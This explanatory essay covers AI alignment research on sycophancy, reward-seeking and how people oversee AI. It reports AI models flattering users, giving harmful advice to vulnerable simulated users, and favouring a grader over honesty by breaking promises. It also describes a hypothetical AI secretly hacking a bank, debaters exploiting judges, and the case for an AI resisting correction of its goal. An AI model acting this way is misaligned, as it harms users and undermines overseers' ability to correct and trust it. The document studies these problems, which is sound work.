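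The users were simulated, and the researchers had instructed them to reward bad behaviour. The experiment shows what training can do if such users exist, but not how many there are. Williams and colleagues argue that even a small minority would be enough to produce harmful behaviour. They saw similar behaviour in larger models from another developer.

The results also complicate Christiano's suggestion that a user could expose manipulation by asking an AI what it was trying to achieve. When the researchers let the model write out private reasoning before it answered, it nearly always justified its harmful advice as good for the user, sometimes by misreading the user's situation. A model like this could say that it was trying to help, and its private reasoning would match, although a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect how it reached its answer. Asking may still be useful, because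 when the researchers confronted the model, it usually either refused to continue or admitted that it adjusted its answers to the user.

### The update OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model many people used in ChatGPT. The updated model was noticeably more *sycophantic*, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too much. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledges that the model also fuelled users' anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company completed the release on a Friday, changed the model's instructions that Sunday night, and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

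The GPT‑4o update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward signals used in training. OpenAI believed that this and several other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited flattery. The company called this an early assessment. The ratings probably contributed to the problem, but we don't know how much. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI had blamed too much attention to short-term feedback.

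OpenAI's decision to release the update had the same weakness as the training, because it also relied on users' approval. The automated test results were good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no test for sycophancy in its release process and decided to trust the users.

The quick withdrawal is evidence that people can tell when a model is flattering them. But they noticed this flattery because it was so heavy. A milder change that users enjoyed could have passed the same checks without an outcry. OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when users like the model.

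### What flattering advice does to people

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied how common such flattery is and how it affects people. They tested 11 models, including GPT-4o, on thousands of questions and statements about personal matters, and counted how often the models endorsed what the user had done or planned to do. On average, the models did so 49% more often than people did. When users described harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature, the models endorsed the acts 47% of the time.

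The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. They chose only posts where other readers had ruled against the poster, but the models took the poster's side in 51% of cases. Because the posts were selected this way, the figure doesn't show that people are always tougher than AI, and readers of one forum may also be too harsh. It does show that someone who asks a chatbot for an outside opinion may get the opposite of the answer other people would give.

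In three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States, participants received advice that either endorsed or criticised their actions. Two experiments used imaginary conflicts. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with an AI. Those who talked to the flattering AI rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale than those who talked to the critical one, and about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger for the imaginary conflicts. In letters that participants wrote to the other person, 50% of those who had received flattering advice apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who had received critical advice.

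Participants also rated the flattering advice 9–15% higher in quality and were about 13% more inclined to ask the same adviser again. A company that trained its model on these ratings would reward the advice that made people less willing to reconcile.

But the experiments compared flattery with criticism and had no neutral condition, so the difference could have come from flattery making people more stubborn, criticism making them more apologetic, or both. For the real conflicts, the researchers had only one person's account of each, and some of the people who felt they were right may have been right. The experiments also measured intentions immediately afterwards, and the effects of political persuasion faded considerably over the following months.

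Participants often described the flattering AI as "objective" or "fair". In one experiment, those who thought their adviser was objective were more strongly affected. People usually ask for advice because they are unsure of their own judgement. If an adviser seems independent and repeats that judgement, people will become more confident without having learned anything. Telling participants that the advice came from an AI made them trust it less but didn't reduce its effect on them.

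### How often this happens in real conversations

*Who's in Charge?*, a study led by researchers at Anthropic, looked for similar patterns in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week of December 2025. An AI model classified the conversations so that no researcher had to read them. It checked for three ways a conversation could leave someone less able to run their own life.

| Risk | What a severe case looks like | Share of conversations with a severe risk | Share with signs that harm had occurred |
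|---|---|---|---|
| False beliefs | The AI confirms a user's delusion | 0.076% | 0.048% |
| Judgements that don't reflect the user's values | The user relies on the AI for moral judgements in general | 0.01–0.1% | None found |
| Actions that don't reflect the user's values | The user hands over many decisions in different areas of life | 0.01–0.1% | 0.018% |

The signs of harm include cases where the risk was only moderate, so dividing one column by the other doesn't give the rate at which severe risks lead to harm. Severe cases are rare, but a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with a severe risk of false beliefs. Moderate or severe risks of some kind were more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle (about 8%) than in those about software (under 1%).

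In conversations that risked giving users false beliefs, the AI agreed with what the user already suspected more often than it invented information, which was rare. The user then built on its agreement. Some users came to believe in elaborate plots against them and ended relationships as a result. Others sent partners or relatives messages the AI had written, then regretted it because the words didn't sound like their own.

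The second row is closest to what Dai meant by value corruption. Finding no cases is weak evidence that none occurred, because the method could detect harm only if the user showed signs of recognising it in the same conversation. Someone who was happy with corrupted values would have shown no such signs. The classifier was also imprecise. Over 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human rating, but the scale had only four levels.

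The researchers also studied more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Those with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds got more thumbs-up ratings than average, as did those in which users had apparently adopted false beliefs. But ratings were well below average when users seemed to have made judgements or acted against their own values, partly because the signs of this often included regret. Users therefore tended to rate harmful conversations above average unless they recognised the harm.

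Users choose which conversations to rate, and the researchers couldn't see how the same people would have rated a different answer, so the higher ratings don't prove that people prefer harmful conversations. The risks grew more common in the rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025. New models may have contributed, and so may changes in who gave ratings or how openly people discussed their problems.

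Another test is somewhat reassuring about how companies now train models. Anthropic's researchers trained a reward model to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, then used it to choose among 32 possible answers to each of 360 difficult requests. The answers it chose were about as likely to encourage unhealthy reliance on the AI as answers picked at random. Combining approval with other goals seems to have removed the incentive to encourage such reliance, but did not create an incentive to reduce it.

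### Whether a model works for its user or its grade

A flattering model may simply have learned to agree with people, or it may have learned to predict what will get a high score from its *grader*, the person or program that rates its answers in training. The second kind of model would be harder to correct, because it could behave well whenever it predicted that a grader would reward good behaviour.

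In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to tell these possibilities apart. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents. One copy learned that its grader liked a certain style of code and that users preferred the opposite, while the other learned the reverse. If each copy then wrote in the style it believed the grader liked, the model was following its grader and not its users.

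The researchers applied this test to versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at four points during a training run that included no safety training. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions more often sided with the grader over users and over OpenAI's leaders. Their choices between users and leaders changed much less. The shift toward the grader was clear in two of the four main sets of tasks, but weaker and less certain in the other two.

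Højmark and colleagues then repeated the test with honesty in place of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool it needed to finish its task. A late version broke its promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded finished tasks and OpenAI's leaders wanted honesty, and 9% of the time if it had learned the reverse. For an early version, the rates were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78.

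The grader in these experiments was a program that checked code, not a person. Nobody has used this method to show that training on users' ratings makes a chatbot pursue the ratings for their own sake. A chatbot that did so would fail Christiano's test of intent alignment. Some of the harm described in this section may therefore come from AI systems that fail at intent alignment and exploit human weakness. This possibility supports his view that researchers should solve intent alignment first. But even an assistant that sincerely tried to do what its user wanted would need evidence of what that was. If it relied mainly on the user's approval, it could honestly conclude that the user wanted flattery.

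### What developers' rules forbid

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec, a public document, as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. An expanded version from early 2025 included rules that models should not steer users towards a hidden agenda and should act as a "firm sounding board" instead of handing out praise, as The Decoder reported at the time. The rule on praise was therefore already in place when OpenAI released the flattering update that April. It had little effect because the company neither checked for flattery before the release nor gave the rule enough weight in training.

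OpenAI also explained that users and developers could override most of the Model Spec. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists the rules against lying and sycophancy among those that apply at the user level, below the rules that OpenAI and developers set. Letting users override these rules makes sense if someone wants a chatbot to play a dishonest character in a story, but it gives less protection to a lonely user who asks for a companion that always agrees with them.

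Anthropic's constitution allows Claude to influence people with evidence, sound arguments, and accurate, relevant appeals to emotion, but not by exploiting psychological weaknesses. If Claude would be uncomfortable telling someone how it was influencing them, it should take that as a warning that something has gone wrong. Companies that build products on Claude may restrict what it does, but may not turn it against its users. The constitution also says Claude should not flatter people or encourage them to rely on it in ways they wouldn't endorse on reflection.

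These rules cover much of the harm described above, including flattery that nobody would call a lie, but they cover Dai's hardest case less well. An AI that sincerely overrates certain moral arguments would be comfortable explaining its influence, so it would notice no warning sign. A user who had accepted the arguments might well, on reflection, endorse that influence, just as Pettigrew's reluctant parent comes to endorse the nudge.

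Testing whether models follow the rules is also difficult. Williams and colleagues' model passed general tests because its bad behaviour depended on clues that the tests lacked. Højmark and colleagues' results suggest that a model may also be honest in a test because it thinks the test rewards honesty. The conversations in *Who's in Charge?* avoid both problems because they came from ordinary use, but they took place before Anthropic published its 2026 constitution. Repeating the analysis each year would show whether the new rules had made a difference.

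After withdrawing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said it would give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That should help with advice people soon regret, such as advice to send a message that ends a friendship, but it would not help with changes that people come to like.

### What European law forbids

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act (2024) has banned some manipulative AI since February 2025. It applies to systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only if they meet all of these conditions:

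- The technique aims to distort people's behaviour substantially, or has that effect.
- It appreciably impairs their ability to make an informed decision.
- It leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made.
- It causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

A separate clause bans AI that causes such harm by exploiting people's age, disability, or social or economic situation.

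The law doesn't require anyone to have intended the harm, so it could cover behaviour that a model picks up in training. If a company released a chatbot like the one in Williams and colleagues' experiment, which encouraged vulnerable people to use drugs, the ban would probably apply. But lawyers could argue over whether a technique that nobody designed was "purposefully" manipulative. The separate clause on vulnerabilities doesn't list gullibility, so it would protect gullible users only if they were also, for example, children or in severe poverty.

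Everyday flattery would be much harder to bring under the ban. One person's failure to apologise is unlikely to count as significant harm, even if millions of people do the same. It would also be hard to prove that a particular user would have apologised without the AI. Cheng and colleagues could detect the effect because they compared hundreds of people who had received different advice, but a court would usually have only one person's history. The slow corruption of values that Dai describes is even further from what the ban covers, because the user is unlikely to regard it as harm.

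## Learning from idealised people instead of actual ones

Training on approval and laws against manipulation both work best when users notice that something has gone wrong, but someone whose values have changed and who likes the new ones won't notice. An AI could instead follow the judgement of an *idealised human*, a hypothetical version of a person who reasons in safe conditions with ample time and information. The AI's standard would stay the same even if the actual person fell for a bad argument.

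Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, gave an early version of this idea in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). He imagined a man called Fred who wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. Handing him box A follows his request but doesn't help him. Fred lacks only one fact, but people may also lack time to think, or have desires they wish they didn't have. Yudkowsky proposed that a very powerful AI should act on what humanity would want if we "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we ..." and had grown up further together. He called this *coherent* extrapolated volition (CEV) because the AI would look for wishes that these idealised people strongly agreed on.

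*A formalization of indirect normativity* (Christiano, 2012) then gave a more precise version. It defined the AI's goal by what a hypothetical person with a computer to help them would eventually decide. In principle, a program could calculate the answer if it ran for an extremely long time. Christiano didn't consider this an adequate solution, but he knew of no earlier precise goal that avoided obviously terrible results when an AI pursued it without restrictions. He later acknowledged a basic worry that an AI might become powerful without being able to work out what such an abstract definition implied.

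### How Dai's hybrid design works

Dai's 2018 proposal deals with that worry by combining an idealised standard with ordinary value learning:

1. Designers give the AI a final goal that refers to what simulated people would conclude after reflecting in a safe setting.
2. The AI can't calculate those conclusions at first, so it learns from actual people, whose views are usually good evidence of them.
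3. As its abilities improve, it estimates the idealised conclusions more directly.
4. If the actual people become corrupted, it can recalculate its aims from the final goal.

Suppose the residents of a town have always wanted to keep a forest, but after a persuasive campaign they ask their AI to have it cut down. An AI that learns only from their answers will conclude that the town's values have changed. An AI with the hybrid design would instead estimate what the residents would think if they had time to check the campaign's claims calmly. It might still decide to cut down the forest, because the campaign might have been right.

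This design also gives the AI less reason to manipulate people. An AI that will adopt whatever goal its programmers choose next week may gain by talking them into an easy one. *Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) examines when an AI that is still learning its values has a motive to influence which values it ends up with, and describes an "indifferent" agent that has no such motive. Under Dai's design, manipulating the programmers would not change the final goal and would only make the AI's evidence about it less reliable.

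When Shah summarised the proposal for the Alignment Newsletter, he first suggested that the AI could turn to idealised people once actual people started contradicting each other a lot. Dai thought this would be too late, because everyone could be corrupted in the same direction. For instance, in Shah's own example of a bad outcome, everyone spends all their time on recreational drugs without side effects. They would be unlikely to check whether this was what they had wanted, and they might never disagree about it.

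Dai therefore wanted the AI to start estimating the idealised conclusions as soon as it could, and to resist changes to its final goal even before then. Once it was powerful enough, it might also undo the corruption. One possible method Dai mentioned was superhuman persuasion, which could look exactly like manipulation to the person being persuaded.

### Two ways to build it

A commenter on Dai's post suggested two ways to implement the design with methods safety researchers had already developed. One uses a *logical inductor*, a program that estimates the results of long calculations before they finish. Designers would specify a simulation of idealised people that needs too much computation to run quickly. A second program would run it slowly and output what the simulated people had said so far, along with what actual people were saying. The inductor would learn from this output to predict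 what the simulated people would say later.

In a hypothetical example, actual people and simulated idealised people have agreed on 95% of questions about everyday life but only 60% of questions about new technology. The inductor could then rely heavily on actual people for advice about schools and much less for advice about brain implants. But the early reports cover only the start of the simulated people's reflection, and another century of it might change their views. The mathematical guarantees for logical inductors concern the long run, so they don't ensure good predictions by the time the AI has to act. Someone would also have to write the simulation, which requires a detailed model of a human mind.

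The other suggestion uses iterated amplification, in which people break up hard questions and AI learns to reproduce their combined answers. These people would demonstrate how to predict what idealised people would say, instead of giving their own opinions. They could use simulations or ask actual people, but would treat the answers with care, for example by considering how an actual person's circumstances differed from the idealised ones and whether something had compromised that person's answer.

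Suppose a user wants to give all their savings to a new movement. One person in the process could look at what the user had read beforehand, another could check the movement's claims, and a third could compare the decision with the user's earlier wishes. This doesn't require a complete simulation of anyone, so it seems easier to start with. But the people making the prediction are actual people too, and if the same movement had won them over, they might sincerely predict that any wise person would join.

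### Whether people in the actual situation know better

Shah doubted that people in a comfortable simulation would always be the better judges. He gave the example of the writer Christopher Hitchens, who considered waterboarding an acceptable interrogation technique but quickly changed his mind after undergoing it. Hitchens must already have known it was very unpleasant, yet he learned something from the experience that descriptions hadn't taught him. Shah also pointed out that actual people's circumstances would be a distributional shift for the idealised people, who might therefore judge those circumstances unreliably.

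Christiano replied that idealised people could have any experience they thought would improve their views. Dai agreed and added that they could wait until they had found a safe way to have it, whereas actual people often have to deal with strange situations before they are ready. Shah had thought the purpose of the simulation was to keep people away from experiences that might corrupt them. He withdrew his objection once he understood that the simulated people could choose their experiences and take them at their own pace.

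This answers the objection as long as people can tell which experiences they need. Someone who had never thought waterboarding might be worse than it sounded would have no reason to try it. Other experiences, such as becoming a parent, can change what a person cares about as well as what they know. The idealised person would then face Pettigrew's problem of choosing for a changed self, though in safer surroundings. A simulation could run two copies of the person, one who has the experience and one who doesn't, and let them discuss it. But if they still disagreed, the AI would have to decide which one to follow.

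Dai wasn't sure whether idealised people should discover their values mainly through experience or through deliberation. He thought they should start by deliberating about that choice. That avoids imposing the designers' answer, but it relies on the idealised people being good at this kind of deliberation from the start.

### How simulated people might go wrong

An idealised person might also conclude that they were probably in a simulation and behave differently as a result, a point Christiano credited to Vladimir Slepnev. Dai worried that, if people turn out to be selfish on reflection, they may serve their simulated selves instead of the actual people they are supposed to help, for instance by asking for a longer and more pleasant simulation. Shah thought this selfishness could also bring back the waterboarding problem, because a simulated person might refuse a painful experience even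 if it would help them make a better decision for someone else.

Designers could hide the truth about their situation from the simulated people, but then the AI's standard would come from people who lacked a basic fact. Telling them would let them reason openly about the actual world, but would also give selfish ones a chance to bargain. Neither choice quite provides both the "ample information" and the safe conditions that idealisation is meant to combine.

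A critic of Christiano's earlier proposal worried that the AI might lead the hypothetical person to choose a goal that was easy to achieve. It might do this even without sending messages, if the person could predict how it would respond to their choice. The reply was that the AI has no such control if the hypothetical process doesn't take the AI into account. That seems right, but this condition limits how freely the person can think about the AI that will carry out their decision.

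The simulation might also be inaccurate. One commenter argued that idealised people would usually be worse than actual people, except in their surroundings. They might be rough predictions of how someone would behave, or stay sane for only an hour at a time. Their advantage is that the AI can consult them when actual people aren't available, and can protect them from outside influence. The commenter suggested that if the first models were good enough, they might help to build more accurate ones, so that early errors wouldn't affect the final result. But a model with distorted values might regard an even more distorted successor as an improvement.

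A different risk is that accurate models of people could help an AI manipulate them. *Garrabrant and Shah on human modeling in AGI* (Bensinger, 2021) discusses whether AI should model people at all. In Shah's summary of the discussion, the main safety reason to avoid such modelling is that it keeps the AI's thinking further from manipulating people. The hybrid design brings it closer, because an AI that can predict what someone would conclude after any argument can also look for the argument that would mislead them. This is a realistic concern, since classifiers in the vision experiments that responded more like people were useful for finding misleading images.

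### Which conditions count as better

Idealisation partly avoids the problem of telling mistakes from values. The AI only has to predict what people would say in the chosen setting, and Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem doesn't rule out predicting behaviour. But to choose the setting, the designers have to assume that people make fewer mistakes there. They also have to decide how long people reflect, whom they talk to, and what counts as safe.

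Someone thinking alone would avoid other people's status games, but might also become strange. Yudkowsky didn't want an AI to predict the person you would become in a padded cell, partly because other people help make us nicer. In a later forum comment, Dai said the problem seemed to need a breakthrough in understanding the right way to reflect, one convincing enough for everyone to accept.

Different people might still reach different conclusions in the same setting. *Time to think about ASI constitutions* criticises CEV for making rather strong assumptions about convergence and coherence. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an entry in an online reference work on alignment, argues that an AI doesn't need people to agree about everything. If people agree that they don't want to be killed but disagree about pizza toppings, it should protect their lives and leave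 the toppings alone. This works well for such easy cases, but people may also disagree about Dai's questions on simulated creatures or the settlement of space, where leaving things alone is also a serious choice.

People might also agree on something terrible. Arbital describes a hypothetical case in which 90% of humanity, even after reflection, would happily own and hurt artificial beings as long as they kept their own rights. Idealisation can help if power corrupts people, because designers can choose conditions in which nobody has power over anyone else, but it can't help in the same way if power only reveals what people already wanted.

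Arbital suggests a check by the people who built the AI. The AI would predict what its builders would think after reflection, and these idealised builders could only accept or reject humanity's verdict. If they rejected it, the AI would repeat the process without the parts of people's reasoning that would disregard others if they had unchecked power. After a second rejection, it would shut down. This might prevent the worst outcomes, but it gives a small group a veto and assumes that the group's values are better.

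### The cost of refusing correction

An AI that resists corrupted people will also resist people who are trying to fix its designers' mistakes, so the case for resistance depends partly on which situation is more common.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that designers build 100 of these AIs, and 30 have a faulty goal or misjudge what idealised people would want. People notice the fault and try to correct it in half of those cases. People also become corrupted in 10 of the 100 cases and order a harmful change, and on average 7 of those 10 AIs have no fault. If every AI resists being changed, this prevents 7 harmful changes and blocks 15 necessary repairs. If only 4 of the 100 AIs are faulty, resistance prevents nearly 10 harmful changes and blocks 2 repairs. If blocking a necessary repair does as much harm as allowing a harmful change, resistance is worthwhile only when fewer than about 17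 of the 100 are faulty.

Nobody knows the actual numbers, but the example shows why designers would need strong evidence before giving up the ability to correct such an AI. They would have to be confident that they had defined the idealised people and their surroundings correctly. They would also need to know that the AI could predict these people's conclusions where those conclusions differ from actual people's, which is where its predictions are hardest to check. Researchers could run a small test by having an AI predict what volunteers will conclude after a month of careful discussion. Success would be encouraging, but it would be only weak evidence that the AI could predict the results of centuries of reflection.

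The AI would also have to recognise when it didn't know what idealised people would want. Yudkowsky wanted a young AI to leave the question open, call a programmer or shut down safely if people's extrapolated wishes became too unpredictable or contradictory. He also tentatively proposed that it should need much stronger evidence to push people towards something they couldn't understand than to warn them off something they would regret. An AI that used idealised people mainly to veto irreversible actions would therefore be safer than one that used them to redesign society. But an AI that was confidently wrong wouldn't trigger any of these safeguards.

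An outside check might catch some of the remaining errors. Yudkowsky considered a "Last Judge", one person who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. But moral progress can look like a disaster to people who haven't been through it. He imagined Americans from 1800 seeing the country in 2000. Even most abolitionists of their time would have recoiled from interracial marriage. If the judge can reject whatever seems shocking, actual people's prejudices limit the AI again. Arbital describes this as a trade-off, because looking at the result tempts people to override it, while not looking could let a fatal mistake through.

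One compromise would be to let people switch the AI off but not rewrite its goal. Dai's argument was only about resisting changes to the final goal, so an AI could follow it and still accept a shutdown. Corrupted people could then turn off a sound AI and build one that agreed with them, which would remove much of the protection Dai wanted. But people who spotted a faulty AI could stop it, and that seems more important while designers are still learning how to build such systems.

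Arbital likewise recommends that anyone's first advanced AI carry out limited tasks, with CEV kept for a later one. Dai saw a danger in a similar plan, which starts with a corrigible AI and switches it to the hybrid design later, because any corruption of values before the switch would probably persist. Arbital suggests that people could agree on the later goal in advance and set up ways to hold one another to it. That would help only if the institutions enforcing the agreement outlasted the values of the people who made it.

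## Protecting the judgement of the people who train AI

Even an AI that will eventually consult idealised people must first learn from ordinary overseers, and it may learn any mistakes they share. Developers have more control over overseers than over users, because they decide who does the job and how. They can train overseers better, show each of them less information, have AI systems argue in front of them, or combine their judgements with those of other people and machines.

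### Training the overseers

Shah hoped that developers could solve human safety problems by training these problems out of the people who supervise AI, partly because this would make the technical work much easier. He wanted overseers to be more cautious and humbler about facts and morals. He imagined each AI having one or more highly trained overseers and learning their patterns of reasoning. If someone asked the AI for a powerful new technology, it would consider whether people were ready before handing it over. This works only if the overseers would make a similar decision.

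Dai asked how anyone could train a person to resist deliberate manipulation. Shah answered that good habits of reasoning would help somewhat, but said he had mostly not been thinking about such cases. In the persuasion experiments, a brief lesson gave people some protection against political arguments from AI, so training probably helps a little. But overseers can practise only on known tricks, and an AI that searches for weaknesses will tend to find the ones their training missed.

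Dai's other objection was that power could corrupt the overseers. For the plan to protect everyone, they and their AIs would have to stop people without the same training from running AI, and Dai thought it would be hard to devise training that reliably prevented corruption. Shah wasn't sure that this ruled out the plan. Such corruption would be hard to test for, because a developer can't find out how someone will use great power without giving it to them. It is easier to test how well an overseer checks code, since the developer can plant errors and count how many the overseer catches.

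### Showing each overseer less

Christiano's *Universality and security amplification* describes a hypothetical group of many copies of Christiano working together on a problem. If each copy has a destructive urge one day in a million, the group can cope, because it will rarely have more than one bad member at a time. An argument that would persuade him to sabotage the work is more dangerous, because it would persuade every copy who read it. Christiano calls such an input an "attack", and it is in effect an adversarial example for a person.

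His remedy is to keep the messages that any one person sees too simple to contain an attack:

1. Find a level of complexity below which no message can corrupt a careful overseer.
2. Break each question into pieces below that level.
3. Give each piece to a different overseer, who sees nothing else.
4. Combine the answers in equally small steps, so that nobody ever sees the whole.

Small messages are attractive because people could check an overseer's response to every possible one. A 20-bit message is a string of 20 zeros and ones, so it has 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible values, enough to encode any four letters of the alphabet. Ten people working full time could check the responses to all of them in about five months if each response took 30 seconds. A page of 500 words from a vocabulary of 10,000 has 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible values. Most are gibberish, but nobody could check more than a tiny fraction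 of the rest.

Christiano felt fairly safe assuming that 100 million (10⁸) messages would not include an attack, and fairly unsafe assuming the same of 10³⁰. *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* converts this range into roughly 10 to 38 words of ordinary English. These limits are Christiano's intuitions, but he suggested a way to test them. Ten people could try about 2 million messages a year, and by deliberately looking for attacks, they might find them 10 to 1,000 times as often as by random sampling. If they found one, developers could try to strengthen the overseer against it.

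Such checking can find messages that make an overseer behave strangely, but the checkers also have to recognise bad answers. If they share the overseer's mistaken belief that a certain animal can't suffer, they will approve answers that reflect it, even if the question is short.

Short messages also leave out context. Someone who translates a French sentence without seeing all of it can't use much of what they know about French. Christiano accepted this loss, and expected that a system built this way might eventually know no French and have to consult a dictionary. Dai's *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* (2018) argues that overseers would likewise lose their sense of how to help people. Much of what we know about reading a request, guessing at unstated wishes and leaving the other person in control can't be written down, and we can use it only when we see the request and its background.

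In Dai's example, a user asks an AI to make them some money, and the AI secretly hacks into a bank because it doesn't know the user would think this wrong. Anyone who knew the user could have predicted the objection, but an overseer who saw only a fragment of the request might not have. Christiano considered this a failure of competence that developers could probably avoid, and he didn't think it was serious enough to stop the user from correcting the AI.

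Christiano hoped that a system with little understanding of its own could learn what it lacked from books and people. Dai thought the same problem would return. If the AI learns from people by showing them large pieces of information, it may corrupt their judgement and then learn from it. If it shows them only small pieces, it won't learn everything they know. Christiano called Dai's objection reasonable but not decisive. He later concluded that the particular method he had proposed for breaking up questions could not work on its own.

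Answers that are harmless separately can also be harmful in combination. Suppose one overseer answers "What does the user want?" and another answers "What behaviour is best according to those values?" The first answer will be only roughly right, but the second overseer treats it as exact, and the behaviour that best satisfies it might include preventing the user from interfering. Christiano preferred to ask what the AI should do given its best guess about the user's values, which leaves room to learn more. Someone has to know to ask the question that way, so overseers still need good training even when messages are small.

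### Debate before a human judge

Overseers may not need to see everything if someone shows them the part that matters. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed a method called *debate* in 2018. Two AI systems argue for different answers, a judge decides which is right, and training rewards the winner. The method relies on the assumption that it is harder to lie convincingly than to expose a lie.

Christiano tried a version with a picture that the judge couldn't see. One player might say the picture shows a cat because the animal has pointed ears, then defend this by describing the lines around the left ear. If the players disagree about a single pixel, the judge can look at that pixel. Christiano thought an honest player could win this game quite easily, even though the judge sees almost none of the picture.

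In 2024, Khan and colleagues reported an early success for debate, with judges who had to answer questions about a passage that only the debaters could read. Debate helped the judges, and making the debaters more persuasive helped them further. But Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, point out that the advantage shrinks when judges can read the passage too. Some of the benefit therefore came from learning what the passage said, so debate may be less helpful to an overseer who has all the evidence but can't understand it.

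*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested debate on people without hiding a source text from them. The 507 participants, divided among five experiments, judged claims about unfamiliar science and technology. About half started with a mistaken belief about the topic, such as that supersonic passenger aircraft had never existed. One group then read a short debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In another group, a single AI argued for one answer, right or wrong, and accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change too small to distinguish from chance.

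The improvement is encouraging, but the judges are still far from reliable. Each question had two possible answers, so guessing would be right half the time. Around 100 people took part in the main debate experiment, so the final figure has a margin of error of about ten points either way. Part of the rise could also have come from people who abandoned a wrong belief and then guessed.

Judges were more often correct when they were more confident. Across the debate and group-discussion experiments, 61.3% of the judgements people made after reading a debate were correct, compared with 75% of those made with at least 85% confidence. Developers could train an AI only on the confident judgements, but they would have to discard almost three-quarters of the data and watch for biases that make people confidently wrong.

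Debate was less dependable with AI judges. Developers would need them because people are too slow to judge every debate in a large training run. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered that of a small model, Gemma-3-4B, from 72.3% to 47.5%.

Elasky and colleagues' results suggest when criticism helps an AI judge. One model solved a programming problem or visual puzzle, and a second model could agree or disagree with the solution. In three of five pairings of models, this criticism made a weaker judge better at telling right solutions from wrong ones, mainly because the judge approved fewer wrong ones. In those pairings, the critic spotted errors better than the judge did, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better at spotting errors than the judge, and the judge tended to report the disagreement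 without checking who was right. Further rounds of argument added almost nothing to the critic's first statement, so a single good critique may be enough.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), researchers used debate to train a model, with a weaker AI as the judge. The model exploited the judge's errors less than it did under ordinary training on an AI judge's ratings. But its accuracy levelled off below what training on verified answers could achieve, and the researchers expect debaters to learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict what the debaters can do.

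Human judges also have weaknesses that debaters could exploit. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) examines whether rhetorical strategies can give one side an advantage with human judges, even when the question has a known answer. Pointing out a flaw in the other side's argument doesn't help if the judge doesn't recognise the flaw.

Debate can also fail because of an "obfuscated argument", a long chain of reasoning containing a mistake that neither debater has enough computation to find. A newer design, prover-estimator debate, is meant to make such arguments lose. One debater breaks a claim into smaller ones, and the other estimates how likely each is to be true. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, lists testing this design with people among the work still to do.

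### When judges make the same mistake

Another question in the agenda is whether developers could get better judgements by pooling many people's answers. This works well for random errors. If 101 judges each have a 60% chance of being right and make their mistakes independently, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. But pooling doesn't correct a *systematic error*, which pushes people in the same direction. If a shared bias gives each of these judges a 60% chance of being wrong, the majority will be wrong about 98% of the time, and a larger group will only make the wrong answer look more certain.

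When Carro and colleagues pooled people's answers after a debate, giving more weight to confident ones, the groups were right 65.3% of the time, up from 45.8% before the debate. Discussion after the debate did not improve accuracy further. When panels were made up of copies of one AI model, discussion could do harm. In panels of three, a judge who alone had the right answer abandoned it 25.8% of the time, while a judge who alone had a wrong answer switched to the right one only 17.7% of the time. But in panels of seven judges drawn from five different models, judges in a correct minority were much less likely to switch than judges in a mistaken one.

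Different AI models can still make the same mistakes. *SLMJury* (2026) found that the best AI judges it tested shared most of their mistakes, so combining them helped little. The best panel of three was right 89.61% of the time, only 0.06 percentage points more often than the best single judge. The paper's formula shows that pooling ten judges reduces the variance of their errors by 90% if the errors are independent, but by only 18% if they have a correlation of 0.8.

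In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) set out what a developer would have to prove to show that debate had made an AI safe enough to use for research. They expect random errors by judges to cancel out over the course of training, but the argument fails if judges make too many systematic errors. Developers could look for such errors by running trial debates in mathematics, where they can check the answers. But judges who do well in mathematics may have unknown biases in other subjects. Buhl and colleagues expect getting good enough human judgements to be one of the hardest parts of the argument.

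More debate can't solve this by itself, because each debate is a shortcut for examining every argument and counterargument. The debaters follow one path to a question that a person can answer. Irving points out that if people systematically answer such questions wrongly, the full examination would go wrong too. Even a debate that perfectly reproduced its result would then reach the same wrong conclusion.

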